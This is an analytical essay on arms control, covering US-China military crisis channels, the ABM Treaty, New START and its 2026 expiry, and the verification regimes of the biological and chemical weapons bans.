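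China has also withheld the meetings during disputes. In August 2022, China suspended the maritime consultations and other regular defence talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The equipment worked, but a hotline cannot help when one government thinks that answering would reward the other.

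Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the channels. Senior officers spoke the next month, and in April 2024 the maritime consultations resumed and the defence ministers held a call. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, described the call as part of a wider effort to improve relations.

The suspension is weak evidence on whether the meetings made encounters safer, because changes in the number of risky intercepts do not match its timing. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The increase began in 2021, before China suspended the talks. American officials then reported a sharp drop after the November summit, months before the maritime consultations resumed. Political decisions in Beijing probably drove both the intercepts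 and the meetings.

The channels have since survived a change of president and a trade war, though talks slowed in 2025. Officers from both sides discussed maritime safety in Hawaii in May 2026. In September the American commander in the Pacific held his first bilateral meeting with the commander of the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, according to China.com (2026). Later that month, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says the group discussed additional channels.

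### Whether safety encourages surveillance

China's deeper objection is that rules for safe encounters make it easier for American ships and planes to spy near its coast. After the Hawaii meeting, the Chinese navy said it opposed actions that undermined China's sovereignty "under the pretext of freedom of navigation" (Reuters, *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says*, 2026). In this view, American forces should prevent incidents by staying away, and a reliable safety rule removes one of their reasons to do so.

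The argument's logic is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States could fly 100 surveillance missions a year near China. Without rules, each flight has a 3 percent chance of an accident, so planners send only the most valuable missions. With rules, the chance falls to 1 percent, and they send all 100. Whether the rules reduce the total number of accidents depends on how many missions planners would have sent without them.

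| Flights that go ahead without rules | Expected accidents without rules | Expected accidents with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

If danger would deter most flights without safety rules, as in the first row, the rules lead to more accidents. If the United States would make nearly all the flights anyway, the rules prevent most accidents. Even then, China would face slightly more surveillance, which it may mind more than the accidents.

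American officials reply that the flights will continue whatever China does, because international law allows them outside a state's territorial waters, which extend twelve nautical miles. China claims a right to exclude foreign warships from its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles, but few other countries accept this. American officials also point out that Chinese ships gather intelligence off other countries' coasts, including Hawaii. American surveillance flights off China resumed about five weeks after the 2001 collision, which supports the claim that they will continue. Danger may deter smaller countries more, because they have fewer aircraft to lose, so China could still gain from it.

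Some Americans also oppose a formal agreement. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo argues that the ordinary international rules against collisions are enough, and that a Cold War-style agreement would cast the two countries as enemies. The second argument is close to China's own stated objection. Pedrozo also contrasts China with the Soviet Union, whose navy operated all over the world. Soviet and American captains equally needed protection from harassment by the other side. For most of the time since 1998, Chinese and American forces have met mainly near China, where the Americans, far from home, had more to lose from an accident. China's navy now sails much more widely, and its interest in mutual rules may grow as its ships spend more time near other countries' coasts.

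## Missile defence and nuclear arms treaties, 1972 to 2026

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements on nuclear weapons on 26 May 1972, the day after their navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each country agreed to stay almost undefended against the other's missiles. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Later treaties also limited warheads, and the last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

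### Why a defence can look like a threat

Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after a surprise attack. A missile defence can weaken that ability even if it is too small to stop a full attack. Suppose state B has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack by state A would destroy 900 of them. Each of A's interceptors has a 50 percent chance of stopping one warhead, and A spreads them evenly over the incoming warheads.

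| A's interceptors | Warheads that hit A if B strikes first | Warheads that hit A if B retaliates with its last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 950 | 50 |
| 200 | 900 | 25 |
| 400 | 800 | 6 |

With 400 interceptors, A could stop a fifth of B's full attack, but 94 percent of B's retaliation if A struck first. B knows that the defence would be most useful to A in that case. B might therefore fire early in a crisis rather than risk losing its missiles on the ground, and in calmer times it would build more of them. B would need about 2,670 warheads to get 100 through after A's first strike, and A might then buy more interceptors.

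In a secret letter in January 1967, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*, President Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that an arms race would bring both sides "colossal costs" and make neither safer. Kosygin at first saw little reason to limit missile defences, which he believed saved lives, and the Soviet Union did not agree to talks until 1968.

The example assumes that A knows very well where B's missiles are, and it leaves out decoys and submarines, which make a successful first strike much harder. It also omits the case for defending against an accidental launch or an attack by a country with only a few missiles, which became a leading American argument in the 1990s.

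### The bargain of 1972

American officials wanted a treaty for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in arms control talks: disarmament, stability and military advantage. In the Nixon administration, the State Department and the arms control agency wanted stability, so they sought to ban missile defences. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted advantage. They expected American electronics to produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they planned a dozen sites.

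Congress was reluctant to fund missile defence. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard decided that if Congress would fund only a couple of sites, a treaty should hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, but Soviet negotiators insisted on equality.

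The treaty text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, has these main terms:

- Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of 1974 cut this to one area.
- Neither side could test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
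- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards.
- Each side would check compliance with its own satellites and other national means. It would not interfere with the other's, or deliberately hide things from them.
- A standing consultative commission would handle doubts about compliance, and the two sides would review the treaty every five years.
- The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

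Both sides could see silos and large radars by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors, and the trade-off between transparency and security hardly arose. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States finished one site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months because Congress thought it was a waste of money. The treaty prevented little that the United States wanted to do until the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted to develop defences in space.

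SALT I froze land-based launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and by 1990 each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

### The commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The consultative commission met in private in Geneva. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and the commission could not impose sanctions. In the 1970s the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity stopped. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans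 made the shelters smaller. According to the official American summary published with the treaty text, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation.

The commission did less well in its hardest case. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. A large inland radar could help to guide interceptors, and a state planning to break out of the treaty's limits and build a nationwide defence would need several. Such radars take years to build, so keeping them out of the interior gave the other side years to respond.

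Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking satellites. An agreed statement attached to the treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, did exempt space-tracking radars from the treaty's limit on large radars. But the radar closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars, and it filled a gap in their coverage of the north Pacific.

The two sides argued for six years. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union in January 1984 and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the matter was settled. Soviet officials complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 they let members of Congress visit the half-built site, and construction stopped the next month. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the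 Soviet Union dismantled it. According to later Soviet accounts, planners chose the site because a legal one in the far north would have cost much more.

Monitoring had worked, since satellites found the radar before it could operate. American diplomats could raise the matter in the commission, but Soviet leaders conceded only once Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty more than the radar. The commission was good at resolving the ambiguities that Chayes and Chayes thought caused most breaches, but it could do much less about deliberate breaches. Those needed the pressure that Downs and colleagues emphasized.

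### Later treaties and two American exits

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Froze missile launchers | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in August 2019 |
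| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in December 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, almost 2,700 by 1991. START I let inspectors visit long-range missile bases. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that the treaties began to require deep cuts in warheads as relations improved. The two governments decided they could manage with fewer weapons, then wrote the lower numbers into treaties, so the treaties may not have caused most of the cuts.

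The ABM Treaty came under pressure in the 1990s from American advocates of missile defence, who thought the technology was ready for serious testing and worried about smaller states such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to adapt the treaty instead of leaving it. In September 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission adopted statements on which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed. Clinton never sent them to the Senate for approval, and Russia refused to go further and permit a limited national defence. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Perkovich points out that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would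 have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

The INF Treaty ended differently. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, and its consultative body did not meet between 2003 and 2016. During those years Russia tested a new cruise missile that, according to the United States, broke the treaty's range limit. Russia denied it and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. These disputes followed a lapse in maintenance, but the lapse may not have caused them. Inspectors visiting bases and factories for the old missiles would probably not have found a new one at a test range. Russia's interest in the treaty was also fading well before the United States made its accusation public in 2014. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that Russia's neighbours were acquiring missiles that the treaty barred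 Russia from having.

### New START

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the 800-launcher limit was meant to prevent either side from quickly exceeding the treaty's limits with stored launchers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

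Each side could make 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. The negotiators had settled the inspection procedures in detail, down to the inspectors' flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*. The governments also exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A Bilateral Consultative Commission handled disputes.

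The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years, the only extension its terms allowed. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections restart, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission.

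Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that any future talks also cover French and British weapons. Russia stopped sending data and the United States did the same, but both countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and, as far as American intelligence could tell, mostly did. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them. In its 2024 report, the department used national monitoring alone to judge that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number.

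On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi just before the deadline. On the day the treaty expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

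### Since the limits expired

American and Russian strategic weapons had twice gone without a treaty cap between 1972 and February 2026, although many accounts describe February 2026 as the first time. The first gap ran from 1977, when SALT I expired, to 1994, when START I took effect, because the Senate never approved SALT II. The second lasted fourteen months, from the expiry of START I until New START replaced it. During most of those years, the two governments kept to limits that did not legally bind them.

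Russia says it is doing so again. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament in February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States has made no such promise, and DiNanno of the State Department said the country could deploy weapons from its reserve if the president ordered it. He also complained that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

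The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could add to its existing forces:

| Force | Possible increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Probably years |
| American submarines | 400 to 500 in practice | Many months |
| American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | No estimate |
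| Russian submarines | 200 to 300, perhaps more later | No estimate |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quick |

Neither government is publicly known to have carried out a large build-up. The United States had more than 1,550 warheads available for nearly 700 missiles and bombers when the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Congress has provided $62 million towards reopening the four missile tubes that the navy closed on each American submarine to comply with New START. Reopening them on all 14 submarines could take the United States past the old limit on launchers. A faster build-up would compete for money and workers with delayed replacement programmes. The next land-based missile, Sentinel, will not enter service until the early 2030s, according to Losey (2026), *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped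 Sentinel nuclear missile*.

Missile defence is a larger break with the 1972 agreements. In May 2025, Trump announced a national system called Golden Dome. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), its purposes include stopping attacks by smaller hostile states and attacks meant to kill US leaders. Its space-based part could require thousands of interceptors in orbit, none of which yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The ABM Treaty would have banned both testing and deploying them.

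Money may limit Golden Dome more than diplomacy does. In November 2026, Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request for it, and the Republican-led committee warned that relying on special budget bills threatened the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money the government had already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

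In August a Kommersant source said that Washington and Moscow were not discussing arms control and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a four-point declaration, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no numbers, dates or procedures. Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

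The sentence on nuclear war comes from a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in November 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). All three countries repeated it in January 2022, along with France and Britain. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), finds the new declaration weaker than the 2022 statement, which included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He adds that the five countries have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. Woolf suggested in July that nuclear states could start by reissuing past statements. The three countries have now done so, but China still rejects limits on its forces, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two.

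### Does mutual vulnerability look after itself?

In debates about nuclear weapons, and now about AI, the ABM Treaty is the standard example of rivals agreeing to protect a deterrence that already existed. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that deterrence needs such help. He argued in 1981 that a state needs only enough warheads to be sure some would survive an attack. Beyond that point, he thought, the balance of forces hardly matters and neither side gains from an arms race. Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when each side can destroy the other no matter what the other does, neither can win a war, so both should become cautious. He knew that the superpowers had kept building weapons as if they could win, and he thought they were wrong to do so.

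In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that states had good reasons to keep trying to escape vulnerability, because a secure ability to retaliate is hard to build and can be lost. They calculated in 2017 that better accuracy had raised an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent three decades later. If they are right, deterrence does need maintenance, but each side does much of that work alone.

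The years after 2002 support parts of both arguments. The United States left the ABM Treaty and built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea. Russia agreed to further cuts in 2002 and 2010 instead of adding thousands of warheads. This fits Waltz's argument, because 44 unreliable interceptors could not stop Russian retaliation.

But Russia also developed gliders, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo to get past future defences, and in 2018 Putin presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal. China has been expanding its arsenal rapidly, and Perkovich thinks this is partly to make sure that enough of its missiles would survive an American first strike. As Lieber and Press would predict, both governments are acting as if they do not trust the United States to remain vulnerable to retaliation.

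Some current American policies could ease arms racing, while others could worsen it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review may put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, a goal that has long driven arms racing. Elbridge Colby, who oversees the review, said in August that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. But he was arguing for more options for limited nuclear use, and the government is also funding Golden Dome.

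New START is a cleaner test of whether restraint weakens without joint maintenance, because inspections first stopped for a reason unrelated to the treaty. The COVID-19 pandemic halted them in 2020, when the United States and Russia both still wanted the limits. Almost six years passed without an inspection, and for the last three the two countries exchanged no data under the treaty either. Both stayed at or very near the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Neither probably had much reason to cheat, since a few hundred extra warheads would not have let it destroy the other's submarines at sea. Satellites would also have revealed a large build-up, so monitoring never stopped completely.

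Each side's knowledge of the other did deteriorate. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates span a wider range, and commanders then ask for more weapons to be safe. The promise not to interfere with satellites has also expired, so if an early-warning satellite fails in a crisis, analysts may now be quicker to suspect an attack. Neither country can remove that suspicion alone, which is the best argument that deterrence needs maintenance that both countries agree on. The argument is still hypothetical, since no such failure has yet caused a crisis.

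### Whether protecting treaties protects cheats

The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control was misguided. He often said that it works best when it is needed least, a remark that Trachtenberg (2025) repeats in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. In Gray's view, states hostile enough to need limits cannot agree on any worth having. Trachtenberg works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Gray helped to found.

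In his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Keith Payne, another founder, uses a version of this argument to criticise the deliberate maintenance of cooperation. He argues that when governments expect talks to improve relations, they come to value the process for its own sake. They are then reluctant to accuse a rival of cheating, and keep observing a treaty long after the rival has stopped.

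The INF case gives this some support. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing the missile as early as 2008 and that they had serious concerns by the end of 2011. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and stayed in the treaty until 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the missile. The United States may have delayed partly to protect the treaty, but its intelligence agencies also had to establish the missile's range, preferably without revealing how they knew it.

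The Krasnoyarsk radar case does not fit Payne's argument well. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a violation within months of discovering the radar, kept up the pressure and stayed in the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. The United States did not excuse Russia over New START either. It declared Russia in violation in January 2023 and later withheld its own data in response.

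Trachtenberg also argues that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint, since its largest build-up of missiles able to destroy silos came after 1972. The build-up did happen, and it shows that limiting defences was not enough to stop an offensive race. However, SALT I permitted most of it, and the United States had started putting several warheads on each missile first. Nobody can know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built against a large American defence. Dodge is wrong that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence. The treaty allowed research and some testing at agreed ranges. Her stronger point is that Russia signed a treaty cutting its forces after the United States gave notice in 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which counts against predictions of an immediate arms race.

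Perkovich replies to Gray that restraint and political relations reinforce each other, so governments that wait for good relations before accepting restraint give up a way to improve them. The INF Treaty, which the two governments signed while still quarrelling over Krasnoyarsk, is the best example for his side, but critics can fairly answer that Gorbachev mattered more than the negotiations. Perkovich also suggests that cheating can be a sign that a deal has become lopsided, in which case governments should consider changing the terms as well as punishing the cheat. Changing the terms would reward some violations, but leaving them lopsided gives the worse-off side a continuing reason to break the deal.

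Maurer argues that both sides of this dispute wrongly assume a treaty has one purpose. People who wanted stability saw the ABM Treaty as permanent, while those who wanted advantage accepted it as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. The second group insisted on the withdrawal clause for that reason, and for them the American exit in 2002 completed the plan. If Maurer is right, rivals can succeed in maintaining a treaty between themselves while support for it collapses at home. In 1997 the commission found terms that American and Russian negotiators could both accept, but by then the American hawks whose support had made the treaty possible no longer backed it.

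## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The superpowers' nuclear treaties mostly set limits on weapons, while two worldwide treaties each ban an entire class of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Nearly every country belongs to both, but members put far more joint work into the chemical ban.

| | Biological ban | Chemical ban |
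|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Central staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | About $2 million | More than €80 million |
| Routine inspections | None | About 240 a year at industrial plants before the pandemic, plus supervision of weapons destruction |
| Who investigates an accusation | The UN Security Council, if it agrees to | The treaty's own inspectors |

### Why the superpowers signed without inspections

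In 1969 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of American chemical and biological weapons. He wanted his staff to stop using a single term for both because he saw them as separate programmes, according to documents summarised in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought disease was too slow and unpredictable to be very useful in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also saw germs as a cheap weapon that poorer countries might use against the United States.

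Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons earlier that year, while the Soviet Union wanted one treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. The British argued that armies valued chemical weapons and would give them up only with thorough verification. A ban on biological weapons could come sooner because fewer armies relied on them. The Soviet Union accepted separate treaties in March 1971.

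When Nixon (1969) endorsed the British draft, he said he would seek "necessary safeguards". The final treaty had fewer safeguards than the draft, which had included a procedure for investigating alleged use. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the Council did not open one.

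The United States could accept such a weak procedure because it had already given up the weapons, though the Soviet Union had not decided to do the same.

### The Soviet programme

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand their biological weapons programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines, and by the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how prominent scientists persuaded the leadership that new discoveries in genetics had military promise. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information through double agents.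 If he was right, inspections of American laboratories might have weakened one of the Soviet motives.

The formula for undetected cheating shows how fragile such a treaty is. About sixteen years passed between the Soviet decision and the first senior defection from Biopreparat. The earlier tables valued mutual restraint at 3 a year and mutual arming at 1. With those values and a sixteen-year delay, if states weight the next year at 0.9, restraint holds only if cheating is worth less than about 3.5 a year. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal, which would put the value of cheating below 3.5, but Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth more.

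The first strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the ban on biological weapons came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments had no right to send inspectors. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the release, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release.

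Without inspectors, governments could also make accusations they could not prove. In 1981 the United States said that the Soviet Union was supplying toxins for use in South-East Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings. The American government never withdrew the charge, but the evidence for it remains weak.

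Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private but said little in public, partly to avoid weakening him or disrupting the nuclear talks. Keith Payne's complaint that governments go easy on cheats to protect diplomacy fits this case better than it fits the Krasnoyarsk radar. Private pressure did get American and British experts into four Soviet sites in January 1991, and Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in April 1992.

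### Visits in the 1990s and the failed protocol

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. Western teams went to Russian institutes in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then toured American and British sites, including Pfizer plants, and said they had found signs of an American weapons capability.

The three governments still had to agree on rules for military laboratories. Russia would not open its own on terms the others accepted, and it also asked for access to sites in other countries. The talks lapsed around 1996. The United States still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The biological ban has no means of verifying such allegations, as GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a programme exists or how large it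 is.

The treaty's members were meanwhile negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories, allowed visits to them and set up investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001, when the draft ran to about 210 pages, the United States rejected it. American officials said the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of military research on defences against disease. Other countries had also been weakening the draft, but the American refusal ended the talks. That September, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret defensive projects, some of which critics thought came close to breaking the treaty.

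Both American objections have some force, and the second is the trade-off between transparency and security. Iraq is the best test of the first, because UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol offered and Iraq still deceived them for four years. However, the inspectors found gaps in Iraq's import records, and the government then admitted part of its biological programme, weeks before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Supporters of the protocol expected declarations to help in a similar way, because a country that cheated would have to make specific false claims that others could check.

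### How the chemical ban works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out three kinds of work under the chemical convention.

Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It must also report each year on civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. The treaty ranks these chemicals by how much legitimate use they have.

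**Routine inspections.** Inspectors watch the destruction of declared weapons and visit civilian plants at short notice. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 industrial visits a year, with about 4,900 plants eligible. At that rate, a random plant would have a 5 percent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 40 percent chance over ten years. The OPCW visits riskier plants more often, but routine visits alone would not deter a government that could spread its cheating across many sites.

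**Challenge inspections.** Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host has no right to refuse, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site.

Challenge inspections began as an American proposal. In 1984 the vice president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse, but it accepted in August 1987. The United States and some of its allies then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see in their own aircraft factories and laboratories, and by 1991 they were asking for weaker rules.

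The compromise lets hosts cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which the inspectors choose. Suppose a site has 20 rooms and inspectors may enter any five. If one room contains something forbidden, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it, and if three do, the chance is 60 percent. The host exposes only a quarter of the site but cannot know in advance which quarter. This protects secrets, but inspectors will miss some small violations. Even with these protections, Congress in 1998 gave the president the power to refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, although the treaty allows no such refusal.

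### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The treaty required members to destroy their stocks by April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012, and both countries missed even the later date. Russia was short of money, and American communities fought plans to burn the weapons near them. In 2011 the members let both countries finish late in return for more reporting and visits. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and inspectors confirmed that the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed.

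The delays were the sort of breach that Chayes and Chayes blamed on limited capacity. The members revised the schedule without a serious quarrel, and the United States and other countries helped pay for the Russian destruction plants.

It is less clear how much of this happened because of the treaty. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the treaty existed, and Russia had little use for ageing stocks that it could barely afford to guard. India provides better evidence of the treaty's effect. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that neither country had chemical weapons. Five years later, after joining the treaty, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, which it destroyed by 2009. Spies had not forced the admission. India may have decided that inspections of its neighbours were worth the embarrassment, though it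 has never fully explained the change.

### Syria and Russia

Syria had not joined the convention when its forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and an international operation shipped the most dangerous chemicals out of the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war.

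Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. Its forces later attacked towns with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, and in April 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and that November Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. In June 2018, OPCW members responded by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that Syria might have more than 100 suspect sites, compared with the 26 his government had declared.

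Inspectors could therefore destroy only what Syria declared, and they could not force it to declare everything. Their work still removed most of Syria's ability to repeat the attack of 2013, and none of the later attacks killed nearly as many people. The initial agreement depended on a threat of force as well as on the treaty.

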